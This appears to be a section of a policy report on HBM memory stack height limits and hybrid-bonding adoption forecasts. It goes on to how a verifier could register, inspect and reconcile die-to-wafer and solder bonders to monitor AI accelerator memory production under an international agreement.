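HBM4 stacks can be no more than 775 µm thick, the thickness of a standard 300-millimetre logic wafer. Jaesik Lee, who heads package engineering at SK Hynix's American subsidiary, said in August 2026 that the limit matches the wafer thickness because a taller memory stack would stick up beside the processor (Tom's Hardware, *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling*). The package maker grinds both down to bare silicon before attaching the cold plate that carries heat away.

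The height of a stack is roughly

stack height ≈ base die + N × (die thickness + gap)

where N is the number of memory dies and the gap is the space that solder takes up between one die and the next. Hybrid bonding reduces the gap almost to zero. A manufacturer that wants more layers under the same limit must therefore use thinner dies, narrow the gap or remove it.

If the base die is 60 µm thick and each gap is 15 µm, each die in a 16-high stack under the 775 µm limit can be (775 − 60) / 16 − 15, or about 30 µm, thick. The 60 µm and 15 µm figures are assumptions, but they fit what is known about current products. Patel's estimate for such dies is also around 30 µm, and Semiconductor Engineering gives 30 to 50 µm for HBM dies in general. Tom's Hardware reports about 50 µm for SK Hynix's 16-high HBM4, but 16 dies of that thickness would total 800 µm, which is over the limit even without a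 base die or gaps.

The gap can also be checked, because Lee said that SK Hynix halved it when going from 12 to 16 layers. With a 60 µm base die, each layer of a 12-high stack has at most 60 µm for the die and its gap, while each layer of a 16-high stack that fills the limit has 45 µm. Since the gap was halved, the remaining gap equals the amount removed, which is at most the 15 µm difference if the dies did not get thicker. The true figure may be lower, which would make solder easier to keep.

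With these assumptions, the greatest possible thickness of each memory die, in micrometres, is:

| Height limit | 16 dies, solder | 20 dies, solder | 24 dies, solder | 20 dies, hybrid bonding | 24 dies, hybrid bonding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 720 µm | 26 | 18 | 13 | 33 | 28 |
| 775 µm | 30 | 21 | 15 | 36 | 30 |
| 900 µm | 38 | 27 | 20 | 42 | 35 |
| 1,000 µm | 44 | 32 | 24 | 47 | 39 |

Under the present height limit, a soldered 20-high stack would need dies 21 µm thick, almost a third thinner than those in a 16-high stack. Such thin dies warp easily. They also conduct heat less well, because a larger share of each die is oxide, which conducts heat poorly. With hybrid bonding, the dies in a 20-high stack could be 36 µm thick, and even a 24-high stack could use dies as thick as today's.

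Raising the height limit removes much of that advantage. At 900 µm, the dies in a soldered 20-high stack could be 27 µm thick, slightly thinner than today's. They could match today's thickness at about 955 µm and reach 32 µm at 1,000 µm. The higher limit would help only until manufacturers wanted 24 layers, which would need 24 µm dies even at 1,000 µm.

### How the limit rose from 720 to 775 µm

The limit was 720 µm up to HBM3E. Published dates for the increase conflict, partly because the companies agreed on it long before JEDEC made it official. TweakTown's *JEDEC chills on next-gen HBM4 thickness*, citing ZDNet Korea, reports that the companies settled on 775 µm in a third round of talks, after the first two failed. Blickman said in mid-2026 that the increase came "over 2 years ago", which means they had agreed by mid-2024.

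In July 2024 JEDEC released some of the HBM4 specifications but left out the stack height, which was not yet final. Asia Business Daily's *JEDEC "Next-Generation Standard Nearing Completion"* attributed earlier delays to disagreement among members over the height. JEDEC published the full standard in April 2025. It sets a thickness of 775 µm for both 12-high and 16-high stacks, according to TrendForce's *JEDEC Finalizes HBM4 Standard, Potentially Easing Pressure on Hybrid Bonding Adoption* (2025). Tom's Hardware's survey of hybrid bonding dates the thickness change to January 2026, which must be wrong.

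Memory makers argued that they had reached the limit of what they could do at 720 µm, and Nvidia and AMD reportedly accepted a higher stack because they wanted a smooth supply of HBM. The companies that make the stacks and those that buy them negotiate the height limit, so they can raise it again if hybrid bonding is still too expensive when the next generation is due.

In March 2026 TrendForce reported talks about raising the HBM height limit to between 825 and 900 µm for future 20-layer stacks. In April, TrendForce's *JEDEC Reportedly Plans to Relax HBM Height Specs to ~900µm* (2026) cited Korean reports that the higher limit would start with HBM4E. By July the range under discussion had risen to between 900 and 1,000 µm for later generations, including 20-layer HBM5, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Reportedly Reconsider Hybrid Bonding Timeline* (2026). All three articles rely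 on Korean press reports of private discussions, and they disagree on which generation would get the higher limit first.

Hybrid bonding in logic chips is one reason for the talks. A processor that TSMC stacks with SoIC is several tens of micrometres thicker than an ordinary one, so the memory beside it can be taller. Nvidia's use of hybrid bonding in its processors could therefore help memory makers avoid using it in memory. But that extra thickness would only raise the limit to somewhere above 800 µm, and a limit of 1,000 µm would need some other change to the package.

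### Other ways to put off the switch

Memory makers can also avoid taller stacks. Solder can easily join 12 layers under the present limit. SK Hynix was mass-producing 12-high HBM4 by August 2026, while customers were still qualifying the 16-high version. A memory executive cited by TrendForce in July said discussions with customers about 16-high HBM were limited and 12-high stacks would probably remain the main form of HBM4E.

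Memory makers could also fit more storage on each die by making it larger. A 16-high stack holds as much as a 20-high one if each die stores 25% more. This uses more silicon per die and more space beside the processor, but it needs no new bonding method. TrendForce reports growing demand for Hanmi's Wide TC Bonder, a thermocompression machine for large dies, which Hanmi plans to launch in 2027 (Chiang, 2026, *Hanmi targets 2027 Wide TC Bonder launch*).

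Samsung's measurements suggest that heat is a weaker reason to switch than it once seemed. Hybrid bonding eliminates the underfill, a filler between soldered dies that conducts heat poorly. According to Ahmad and colleagues, hybrid bonding reduced the stack's thermal resistance, the rise in temperature for each watt of heat, by about 19% compared with soldering, and by 29% with four times as many copper pads. In a complete package with two processor dies and eight stacks, the memory's total thermal resistance fell by only 3.5% with air cooling and 7.7% with liquid cooling. The reduction was smaller because hybrid bonding doesn't improve the rest of the path heat takes out of the package.

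Samsung estimated that its package could use about 4% more power at the same temperature. That gain is useful but would hardly justify replacing a production line. Samsung claimed an improvement of more than 20% at an Nvidia conference in March 2026, but that number is close to the figures for the stack alone and probably refers only to the stack.

Both South Korean companies are also testing other ways to remove heat from HBM5. Samsung's Heat Path Block and SK Hynix's iHBM add structures that carry heat out of the package. Lee said that SK Hynix cannot add its heat blocks to any generation already in design, so they will not help HBM4E, but they could be ready for the generation in which most forecasters expect hybrid bonding.

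### Pressures towards hybrid bonding

Blickman argues that memory makers will still need hybrid bonding under a higher limit, because a taller package improves neither performance nor heat dissipation. He attributes the relaxation partly to a severe memory shortage, which has led the industry to prefer more stacks of ordinary quality over fewer of the best. Besi stands to gain if customers believe him, but SK Hynix's head of package development, Lee Kang-wook, has also said that hybrid bonding will be essential at 20 layers or more. The height budget supports Lee's claim if the limit stays at 775 µm, but much less so if it rises to 1,000 µm.

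The number of connections is growing too. HBM4's data interface is 2,048 bits wide, twice the width of HBM3's, and Semiconductor Engineering expects HBM5 to double it again to 4,096. Samsung's HBM5 targets may point to the same width, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung teases new HBM5 with twice the performance of HBM4E*. Fitting twice as many pads into the same area would require reducing the pitch from 10 µm to 10 / √2 µm, or about 7 µm, which is finer than solder currently allows.

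However, memory makers may not need to fit the connections into the same area. At a 10 µm pitch, 4,096 pads would occupy about 0.4 mm² of a die that covers roughly 100 mm². A real die needs many more pads for power and control, and designers cannot place them anywhere they like, but they may have room to spread the connections out. Larger dies would give them more room. A wider interface therefore makes hybrid bonding more attractive but does not clearly force memory makers to adopt it.

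A more radical redesign might prompt memory makers to switch to hybrid bonding. Samsung wants to stack DRAM directly on a logic die that contains some of the customer's own circuits, and TrendForce reports that hybrid bonding will be particularly important for such custom HBM. According to Ahmad and colleagues, Nvidia has announced that Feynman, a future AI processor, will use custom HBM, though this does not commit Nvidia to hybrid bonding. *Samsung bets on zHBM as 2.5D memory nears its limits* (Wang, 2026) describes another Samsung project, which would stack memory vertically instead of placing it beside the processor. Samsung wants the whole system to speed up AI responses from about 100 to 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) per second for each user.

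If memory goes on top of the processor, the old height limit matters much less, and the main purpose of the design becomes short, dense connections. Hybrid bonding could then enter AI memory through a few expensive custom products while standard HBM continued to use solder.

### What the memory makers are preparing

Samsung, which has the largest known plan, is setting up a line of about 50 die-to-wafer bonders for both HBM and logic at its Pyeongtaek site in South Korea. The first deliveries are due around the end of 2026. At the output per bonder estimated earlier, 50 machines could stack memory for 1.2 million to 3.9 million accelerators a year if Samsung used them only for HBM and every stack worked.

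Samsung does not expect to use hybrid bonding tools in large-scale production soon. TrendForce cites two Korean publications, one of which puts the start at 2029 and the other at around 2030. A gap of three years or more between the first deliveries and full production would match what Besi's customer in Taiwan experienced. Samsung is also bringing in equipment that uses ultrasound and X-rays to find voids in hybrid bonds, and is developing some of it with the American company Onto Innovation.

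SK Hynix has been more cautious. Industry sources claimed in March 2026 that it had ordered its first hybrid bonding system for mass production, a single integrated line from Applied Materials and Besi for about $15 million. In August, Lee said he did not expect hybrid bonding to be ready for HBM4E. SK Hynix solders its stacks by mass reflow, in which a machine places all the dies and then melts all the solder at once. The company is extending this process to 16 layers, and Lee said the main difficulty is filling the narrower gaps while keeping the thin dies flat.

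Micron has disclosed less, though TrendForce lists it among Besi's customers for hybrid bonders. Blickman said in mid-2026 that one of the three memory makers was evaluating Besi's machines for production and that another was starting. He hoped that customers who need better performance and less heat would make some use of hybrid bonding in HBM4E, or even in HBM3. This small-volume use could begin well before a general switch.

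### Comparing the forecasts

Forecasts for hybrid-bonded HBM have a poor record. Bits&Chips (2023) quoted Blickman describing the spread of hybrid bonding as "First logic, now memory" and expecting volume to increase significantly in 2025 and 2026. Besi's orders rose, but mainly for logic. In April 2024, Samsung announced it had built a 16-layer HBM4 stack with hybrid bonding. It publicly committed to the method for HBM4 in May 2025, a month after JEDEC published the standard that made hybrid bonding unnecessary. Samsung and SK Hynix then both used solder for HBM4.

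Later forecasts are more cautious. TrendForce found that the manufacturers had not decided how to bond 16-high HBM4 and HBM4E but had confirmed hybrid bonding for 20-high HBM5 (TechPowerUp, 2024). The market research firm Counterpoint Research calls HBM5 the real turning point (Lim, 2026, *SK hynix to adopt hybrid bonding early, launch HBM5 in three years*).

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | When HBM would use hybrid bonding |
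|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | TrendForce, reported by TechPowerUp | 20-high HBM5; undecided for 16-high HBM4 and HBM4E |
| April 2026 | Counterpoint Research, reported by Lim | Main transition with HBM5, around 2029 to 2030 |
| July 2026 | Industry forecasts reported by TrendForce | 16-high HBM4E at the earliest |
| July 2026 | Samsung's plans, reported by TrendForce | Large-scale production in 2029 or 2030 |
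| August 2026 | SK Hynix, reported by Tom's Hardware | HBM5 at the earliest |
| October 2026 | Zhang and colleagues | Not before 2029, if at all |

Most of these forecasts are compatible because some are about the first use of hybrid bonding and others are about large-scale use. The first commercial product could come in 2027 or 2028, and a general switch in 2029 or 2030. HBM4E should reach production around 2027, but even Samsung, one of the most active developers of hybrid bonding, would use it for only part of its 16-high HBM4E, according to TrendForce's March article.

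The agreement between Samsung and SK Hynix on HBM5 is better evidence than the number of forecasts, because the two companies have different incentives. SK Hynix leads the HBM market with a solder process and has reason to keep it. Samsung has been trying to catch up and would benefit from a change of technology, yet its reported plans put the switch no earlier than Lee's statement does. SEMES forecasts serious use only after HBM5, which is later still.

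Zhang and colleagues are the most sceptical. They write that the market had expected HBM to become the main source of demand for die-to-wafer bonding from 2028. Their "if at all" applies to that method, so it doesn't rule out memory makers bonding whole wafers instead. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix rethink hybrid bonding timeline for next-gen HBM*, reports that industry sources think the case for an early switch has weakened but still expect the technology to matter in the long run.

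Process problems could delay even HBM5. *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (Chiang, 2026) cites the high temperature and dishing, in which polishing hollows out the copper pads. These problems add to the cost and yield losses that have kept memory makers using solder so far, though better tools may solve both.

The best available guess is that memory makers will adopt hybrid bonding at large scale with HBM5, in 2029 or 2030, with a substantial chance that they do so later. In late 2023, Blickman forecast that volumes would grow in two to three years. Three years later, a general switch is still about three years away. Plans for a verification system based on hybrid-bonded HBM should allow for at least one more delay.

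The next strong evidence will probably come from JEDEC, which usually settles key specifications 12 to 18 months before a product reaches the market. If HBM5 launches in 2029 or 2030, that schedule would put the decision on stack height between about mid-2027 and late 2029. A limit close to 775 µm for 20-high stacks would make hybrid bonding hard to avoid, while one close to 1,000 µm would let memory makers keep solder for another generation.

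## What a register and inspections of bonders could show

A register backed by inspections could show where nearly every declared die-to-wafer bonder is. It would give a verifier much weaker evidence of how much memory those machines make, and no evidence about undeclared machines.

### Where the parts of the scheme come from

No published proposal works out a monitoring scheme for hybrid bonders, but proposals for monitoring chips or chipmaking equipment in general contain most of the parts. Scher and Thiergart want key chip plants to register with a central verifier, and firms to document each transfer and storage of components, a practice called chain of custody. Inspectors would also visit fabs and audit their inventories. Scher and Thiergart think these visits could begin within a year, given strong political will, but they leave the details of tracking production to later work. Baker's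 *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* discusses in more detail how inspectors could check a state's account of its chipmaking machines.

The right-hand column of the table is an adaptation of these ideas to bonders, and nobody has tested it.

| Part of the scheme | Published proposal | Adaptation to bonders |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline declaration | Scher and colleagues: states register their AI chips within 120 days | States list every bonder, including idle machines and prototypes |
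| Supplier and buyer reports | Al Ramiah and colleagues: suppliers declare the equipment they make | The verifier matches both sets of reports by serial number |
| Checks on site | Baker: inspectors search fabs for undeclared machines | Inspectors see every bonder, not a sample |
| Notice of moves | Scher and colleagues: 14 days' notice before chips move | The same notice for moving, lending, selling or scrapping a bonder |
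| Production records | Baker: instruments on machines measure output | The verifier compares placements with dies received and stacks shipped |

### A baseline declaration

Each state would begin by listing the maker, model, serial number, owner and location of every bonder on its territory, including broken ones. In the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. The same rule would suit broken bonders, since their owners might repair them.

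A declaration alone shows only what a state claims to have, but it is still useful because a state that lies must lie in detail, and the details may conflict. Baker gives an example from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Syria told the agency that it had bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral, to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration.

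Companies would dislike the declaration because it would reveal their capacity and plans. Besi does not name the customers in its order announcements, and a memory maker's rivals would want to know if it had just installed 50 bonders. But states have shared more sensitive information. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and a classified side agreement to their 1991 START treaty covered the coordinates and site diagrams. A verifier could keep the register of bonders confidential in the same way.

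### Supplier reports matched with buyer declarations

Suppliers would report every bonder they delivered, and buyers would report every bonder they received. Arms control has used double reporting before. In the 1990s the United Nations required both Iraq and its suppliers' governments to give notice of certain exports to Iraq before shipment, naming the item, supplier, end user and expected date.

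Nuclear safeguards have a similar rule. The *Additional Protocol to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* and other European states requires governments to report the identity, quantity and intended location of listed nuclear equipment they export. The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998) also lets the agency ask an importing state to confirm what the exporting state reported.

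When a Dutch supplier and a Korean buyer separately report the same serial number, the verifier has good evidence that the machine exists and reached its buyer. The evidence is weaker if both companies belong to one group, as SEMES and Samsung do, or answer to one government that wants to hide the sale. It also goes out of date quickly, since the buyer may later move the machine. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments could monitor AI hardware the way the US Blue Lantern programme monitors arms exports, with checks before licensing, before shipment and after delivery. A visit soon after delivery would confirm that a bonder had reached the declared plant.

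These reports would expose suppliers' customer lists and the timing of sales. They could omit prices and technical settings, which a verifier does not need.

### Checking the machines on site

Inspectors would then visit each plant, find the bonders and compare their serial numbers with the register. According to Baker, nuclear inspectors rely heavily on simple methods such as looking, counting and measuring. They also save a great deal of work by examining random samples large enough to give about a 90% chance of detecting diversion of the most sensitive material.

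Inspectors might as well ask to see every bonder, because even two missing machines matter and sampling would save little work. If two of 160 bonders were missing, inspectors would have to ask for 110 at random to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the missing two.

Inspecting the bonders would be a modest job. Besi's 23 customers might keep them at about 50 sites, though this number is a guess. Visiting each site four times a year would take 200 inspections, compared with the roughly 2,900 a year that the IAEA carried out in 2019 and 2020.

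A serial number is weak proof of a bonder's identity if the owner is a state that wants to cheat. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers on chips would not withstand a determined adversary, and a bonder's serial plate is probably easier to copy. Inspectors could also record the serial numbers of major parts inside the bonder, attach seals that show tampering, and bring one of the supplier's engineers to confirm the model.

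Inspectors could look for undeclared bonders at a declared plant by comparing the building with its floor plans, as the IAEA does to find hidden rooms. They could also watch the gates, as the United States and the Soviet Union did at a few missile factories. Each country stationed 30 monitors, who checked every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile.

Inspectors can confirm that a machine is in place on the day they visit, but not what it did the week before. They would also see how a company arranges its production line and which other tools it has bought, so the company would want to escort them and control what equipment they bring in, as is normal in nuclear inspections.

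### Moves, resale and scrapping

Scher and colleagues would require 14 days' notice and approval before any AI chip moves, and an updated register every 90 days. If the register for bonders were also updated every 90 days, but moves needed no notice, a machine that left its plant just after an update could be missing for 90 days. In that time, a slow bonder making 500 placements an hour could stack memory for about 5,900 accelerators, and a fast one making 1,600 an hour could do so for about 18,900. Both figures assume perfect yield and that the machine starts work at once. In practice, reinstalling such a delicate machine and getting good bonds from it would probably take much of the 90 days.

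The IAEA faces the same problem and bases the interval between inspections, typically one, three or twelve months, on how quickly a state could turn each material into a weapon. A verifier could base the interval for bonders on how many accelerators it was prepared to miss, and use cameras and seals where it could not visit often enough.

Resale is a greater worry than smuggling. Chris Miller, a technology researcher at Tufts University quoted by Export Compliance Daily (2024), said that advanced chipmaking tools are hard to smuggle but that a chain of sales can hide the final user. He expected governments to require something like GPS tracking on complex tools, and said that many companies can already do this to some extent. A tracker would help more against a careless dealer than against a state. Scher and Thiergart consider GPS easy to fool when used to locate chips, and GPS on a bonder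 would have the same weakness.

Inspectors would also need to witness the scrapping of bonders. In the draft agreement, inspectors oversee the destruction of chips and issue a certificate, and owners may not salvage parts without permission. The salvage rule would matter most for a bonder's bond head and alignment system, which could help someone rebuild a machine or keep an unregistered one running.

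Advance notice of moves would reveal business plans, such as a new factory or a decision to abandon a product. It would also slow ordinary repairs unless the rules let an owner quickly return a broken machine to its supplier.

### Matching dies with stacks

The checks so far establish only the most that a plant could produce. To learn what it did produce, a verifier would need to balance its dies, much as an accountant balances cash:

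dies received = dies in good stacks + dies in faulty stacks + rejected dies + increase in stock

Baker suggests fitting instruments to chipmaking machines to measure their output. On a die-to-wafer bonder, such an instrument could count placements, and the total should match the number of dies in good and faulty stacks. If the plant sells its stacks to another company for packaging, that company's receipts provide an independent check on the number shipped.

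False reports of waste would be the hardest problem. Suppose a slow bonder makes enough placements for 192,000 stacks a year and 72% of them work. If the plant reported a yield of 62%, it could hide about 19,000 good stacks a year, enough for 2,400 accelerators, and the number of placements would still match the reported total of good and faulty stacks. With 50 bonders, the plant could hide memory for 120,000 accelerators a year. The verifier would therefore have to make the plant keep its faulty stacks until inspectors had counted them and tested some.

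Gate inspectors could probably stop a bonder from leaving unnoticed, but they would not help much with memory stacks, which are far smaller. Each stack is 11 millimetres square and 775 micrometres thick, so the 80,000 needed for 10,000 accelerators would take up about 7.5 litres before packing.

A small difference between a plant's records and its stock would not prove cheating. The Department of Energy's *Material unaccounted for* quotes the IAEA as saying that this difference should be zero at sites that hold countable items, but that measurement errors make some difference normal at sites that process loose material. A stacking plant falls between the two, because its dies are countable but some break.

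Production records would also be the most sensitive part of the scheme. They show yield, which largely determines memory makers' costs and is not published. Instruments that reported only weekly totals would conceal process details but not yield. Plant operators might accept this only if the verifier's staff could not pass the figures to competitors.

### A worked reconciliation

Suppose suppliers report that they have delivered 160 die-to-wafer bonders. Inspectors find 154 and see documents for the scrapping of four more. The NRC's *Nuclear Material Control and Accounting*, a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the standard formula for such a comparison:

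inventory difference = (beginning inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

With no bonders at the start, the result is (0 + 160 − 4) − 154 = 2, so two are missing. Two bonders could stack memory for about 48,000 accelerators a year in the slow case and about 153,000 in the fast case. Even if only 20% of the stacks worked, two bonders in the slow case would supply memory for 9,600 accelerators a year.

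The calculation depends on the suppliers' total and the number of machines scrapped, neither of which inspectors checked themselves. The table shows what happens if either is wrong.

| What is really true | Bonders missing | Accelerators a year, slow case | Accelerators a year, fast case |
|---|---|---|---|
| The records are correct | 2 | 48,000 | 153,000 |
| The owners kept all four "scrapped" machines | 6 | 144,000 | 460,000 |
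| The suppliers left out eight old sales that inspectors have not found | 10 | 240,000 | 767,000 |

The formula gives two in all three cases, so a verifier should spend at least as much effort on old sales records and scrapping certificates as on counting machines.

Comparing totals alone can also mislead. If three of the 154 machines had serial numbers that no supplier had reported, inspectors would have found only 151 of the 160 delivered. Five would then be missing, and somebody would have to explain where the three extra machines came from. The verifier should therefore match individual machines as well as totals.

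A difference of two would not prove cheating either. A bonder might be in transit or back with its supplier after an evaluation, or a clerk might have counted an integrated system twice. For countable items, the NRC treats any difference as a serious problem, because someone has lost, diverted or misplaced the item or the bookkeeping is inadequate. For larger discrepancies in nuclear material, the required response escalates from a documented investigation to a new inventory and, if a major discrepancy remains unexplained, a complete shutdown of the plant. With bonders, inspectors could use the serial numbers to find out which two machines to look for and who last had them.

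If inspectors found nothing in those records, they could look for the memory wafers. In the slow case, two bonders running all year would use about 6.1 million dies, or roughly 12,000 wafers. A fab would have to make those wafers, so inspectors might detect the violation from its accounts even if they never found the bonders.

### What the accounts would miss

In the early 1990s, inspectors discovered that Iraq had nearly built a nuclear weapon using secret facilities. The discovery showed the limits of nuclear accounting, because safeguards at the time concentrated on sites that states had declared. In response, governments negotiated wider powers for the IAEA, including access to undeclared places. But Baker finds that the IAEA still depends on tips from national intelligence agencies. It has investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear sites in four states, and in three of them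 such tips were the main or only reason it began looking.

Hidden bonders would be harder to confirm than hidden uranium. Uranium and plutonium give off radiation and leave particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth. A bonder leaves no comparable trace once its owner has moved it. Inspectors would need good intelligence about which sites are suspicious and the right to visit them at short notice.

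The largest gap is toolmakers outside the agreement, which would not have to report their sales. The draft agreement would normally bar transfers of equipment to states that had not joined, but those states could still build their own. If a member state bought bonders from an outside supplier, the verifier would have to rely on the buyer to report how many. China's membership is especially important because it has its own toolmakers.

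Old sales are hard to trace even among parties to the agreement. Suppliers may have lost records or sold a product line, and some customers no longer exist. Service records could help locate some of these machines, because a bonder in regular use needs spare parts and software updates. Those records would not reveal a bonder that had been stored unused for years.

A correct register can also mislead if an owner switches a bonder from processors to memory. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors oversee any monitored chip plant that changes its purpose, and a similar rule could require owners to give notice before switching a bonder to a different product. Inspectors could check compliance by looking at the dies going into the machine, since a thin memory die looks quite different from a processor die.

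The output per bonder can also change over time. If an upgrade doubled each machine's speed and better dust control doubled the share of stacks that work, the same machines could supply four times as many accelerators. A verifier without production records would not know about the increase.

### Whether a finished stack shows how it was bonded

An engineer can tell whether a stack is soldered or hybrid-bonded by cutting through it and looking for solder under a microscope. X-rays might show the difference without destroying the stack.

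The edges of a stack may also show which type of hybrid bonder made it. A stack cut from bonded wafers should have layers whose edges line up exactly, while a stack of dies cut before bonding should have slightly uneven edges. This follows from how the two methods work, but no published test shows how reliable the check would be. Collective bonding could also mislead an inspector, because it uses separately cut dies but can make the final bond with a wafer-to-wafer machine.

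Such tests would give the verifier evidence that does not depend on anyone's declaration. For example, inspectors might seize an accelerator from an undeclared data centre and find a hybrid-bonded memory stack in it. If every stack carries an identity number and the number on this stack is missing from every declared plant's records, someone has either used an unregistered bonder or hidden part of a registered bonder's output. The same would be true if a plant that claimed to use only solder shipped a hybrid-bonded stack.

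The test cannot identify the individual machine or show how many other stacks it made. Finding solder would mean that the cheater did not need a hybrid bonder for its memory and that inspectors should look for thermocompression or reflow equipment. Cutting up stacks would expose the maker's die thickness, pitch and internal design. Competitors can already buy many products and take them apart, so the main concern would be samples from products not yet on sale.

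### The four tests for each type of bonder

The two types of bonder do very differently as chokepoints.

| Test | Die-to-wafer bonders | Wafer-to-wafer bonders |
|---|---|---|
| The chips that matter need the step | Fails for HBM today; passes for some accelerators with stacked logic | Fails for HBM today; could pass if memory makers bonded whole wafers |
| Suppliers are few | Passes: one in volume production, perhaps six later, plus Chinese makers | Passes for now: three well-known makers, plus Chinese makers |
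| Inspectors can tell the tool apart from tools for other uses | Partly passes: most machines stack logic, and they could switch to memory | Fails: most machines make image sensors or flash memory |
| Inspectors can count the tools and find them | Passes if suppliers share their records | Doubtful: more than ten years of sales and no published totals |

A register of die-to-wafer bonders would be harder to compile later, because there will be more suppliers and many more machines by the time HBM needs them. If orders continued at the rate of the first nine months of 2026, Besi's total would approach 500 by the end of 2029. Inspectors could still visit that many if the verifier had recorded the machines as suppliers delivered them.

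Wafer-to-wafer bonders justify less effort. A verifier could reasonably ask only for a basic declaration of each machine and inspect only plants that also handle DRAM wafers or separately cut memory dies.

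## How the switch would change the verifier's work

A verifier will probably have to watch both solder machines and hybrid bonders for several years. Thermocompression bonders will still be able to make useful memory after most new HBM is hybrid-bonded, so keeping a list of hybrid bonders would add to the verifier's work before it replaced any of it. No published proposal covers this change. The three periods below are inferred from the adoption forecasts, and their dates are as uncertain as those forecasts.

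### Three periods

| Period | Possible dates | Tools to watch | What a register of hybrid bonders would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid bonding mainly in logic | Now until about 2028 | Solder equipment at HBM plants; die-to-wafer bonders that stack processors | All HBM |
| Both methods in use for HBM | From about 2028 into the early 2030s | Solder equipment and hybrid bonders | Most HBM at first, and any secret output from solder machines |
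| Hybrid bonding dominant in new HBM | Early 2030s at the earliest | Both types of hybrid bonder; surviving solder machines | Older kinds of HBM |

Today, inspectors could learn nothing about HBM output from even a perfect register of hybrid bonders. The register would include the machines used to make accelerators with hybrid-bonded logic, such as AMD's MI300, but inspectors would have to find out whether each machine was stacking those or ordinary server processors.

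For memory, the verifier would currently do better to station inspectors in HBM plants than to list every solder machine. Many electronics factories have placement machines and ovens of the general kind that SK Hynix's reflow process uses, so such a list would be long and not very informative.

Solder and hybrid bonding would both be in use once a memory maker started selling hybrid-bonded HBM. The tallest stacks and some custom products would probably switch first, while 12-high stacks continued to use solder. Inspectors would then need to know which method each production line used.

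Even when hybrid bonding dominates, a register of die-to-wafer machines might miss some of the newest memory. Samsung is developing zHBM, a design that places HBM on top of the processor. TrendForce's *Samsung Showcases zHBM at FMS 2026* (2026) cites Samsung's technology chief, Song Jae-hyuk, as saying that zHBM will use multi-wafer-to-wafer bonding, which joins several whole wafers into one stack. If that succeeds, the verifier would have to watch wafer-to-wafer bonders much more closely, even though they have many ordinary uses.

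### Why the middle period is the hardest

A verifier could safely ignore solder machines only if they could no longer make memory useful for AI chips, which is unlikely to happen soon. SK Hynix's 16-high HBM4 holds 48 gigabytes per stack, according to Tom's Hardware, so a 12-high stack of the same dies would hold 36. Even if solder machines could make only 12-high stacks, eight such stacks would give an accelerator 288 gigabytes, more than three times the H100's 80. The H100 is a relevant comparison because the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues limits undeclared chips to the computing power of 16 H100s.

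Companies may consider soldered HBM4 obsolete by the early 2030s, but accelerators that used it would still count towards a limit on AI chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that dangerous AI systems may come to need less computing power, which could make old memory more useful to a cheater.

The fleet of solder bonders is also still growing. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Hanmi Semiconductor speeds up HBM tool output and plants US flag* that Hanmi is rushing to make more HBM bonding equipment and has warned that demand could exceed supply from 2027. Hanmi benefits if customers hurry to order, but its product plans also suggest that the fleet will keep growing. It is selling the TC Bonder 4, a thermocompression machine for HBM4, and preparing the wider model for 2027, Chiang reports. According to 권, Hanmi is reportedly discussing sales of thermocompression bonders to Terafab, Elon Musk's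 planned American chip plant. If that deal goes ahead, the verifier may have another site to visit.

Watching both fleets would take less than twice the work, because the verifier could ask most of the suppliers for both sets of delivery records at once, and the two kinds of machine will often be in the same plants. The hard part would be tracing solder machines that owners sell or store as they replace them.

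### How much output a hybrid-only register would cover

Suppose declared plants make 40 million HBM stacks a year, enough for 5 million accelerators with eight stacks each. This is a round number, not an estimate of actual production. If all hybrid bonders work at the same rate, then

share of declared output covered = hybrid share of output × share of hybrid bonders on the register

The table assumes that the register is complete, that total output stays the same and that nobody scraps a solder machine.

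| Hybrid share of HBM output | Declared stacks covered | Declared stacks missed | Solder capacity left idle, in stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 40 million | 0 |
| 20% | 8 million | 32 million | 8 million |
| 80% | 32 million | 8 million | 32 million |

At an 80% share, the register covers memory for 4 million of the 5 million accelerators, so it looks much more useful. But the switch has left enough solder machines idle to stack memory for another 4 million accelerators a year.

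The hybrid share of declared output does not show how a cheater makes its memory. A state that secretly kept 1% of the original solder machines could stack memory for 50,000 accelerators a year, if it had enough dies. A hybrid-only register would cover none of that memory in any row of the table. The state would have good reason to choose solder, because it could buy used machines cheaply, hire people who knew the process and avoid the machines that inspectors were watching.

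The number of solder machines left idle would depend on how much HBM production grew. If total output had risen to 60 million stacks by the time hybrid bonding reached a 20% share, plants would solder 48 million stacks, more than the 40 million they started with. They would then need more solder machines just as the verifier began tracking hybrid bonders in memory plants. At an 80% share, total output would have to reach 200 million stacks, five times the original number, to keep all the original solder machines busy. With slower growth, many of those machines would become available for resale, storage or diversion.

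### Custom memory and the path to fewer sites

HBM is becoming less standardised, which affects where inspectors can count it. In custom HBM, the DRAM stack stays much the same, but designers tailor the base die beneath it to a particular accelerator. Samsung has made its base dies with a 4-nanometre logic process since HBM4. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung reveals three-phase HBM roadmap that puts logic and compute inside memory* describes the company's plan to move more of the processor's functions into the base die and finally put the processor directly under the DRAM.

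Custom base dies would initially give a verifier more records. *삼성도 TSMC와 손잡나…'맞춤형 HBM'이 허문 반도체 경계* (Kwon, 2026) reports that SK Hynix uses TSMC's logic process for its HBM4 base dies. Micron has confirmed that TSMC will make its next generation of base dies, according to *Samsung reportedly taps TSMC for custom HBM base dies* (Hsiao, 2026), and SK Hynix is reportedly considering Intel as well. Samsung may let customers choose between its own foundry and TSMC, but it has no firm contract with TSMC.

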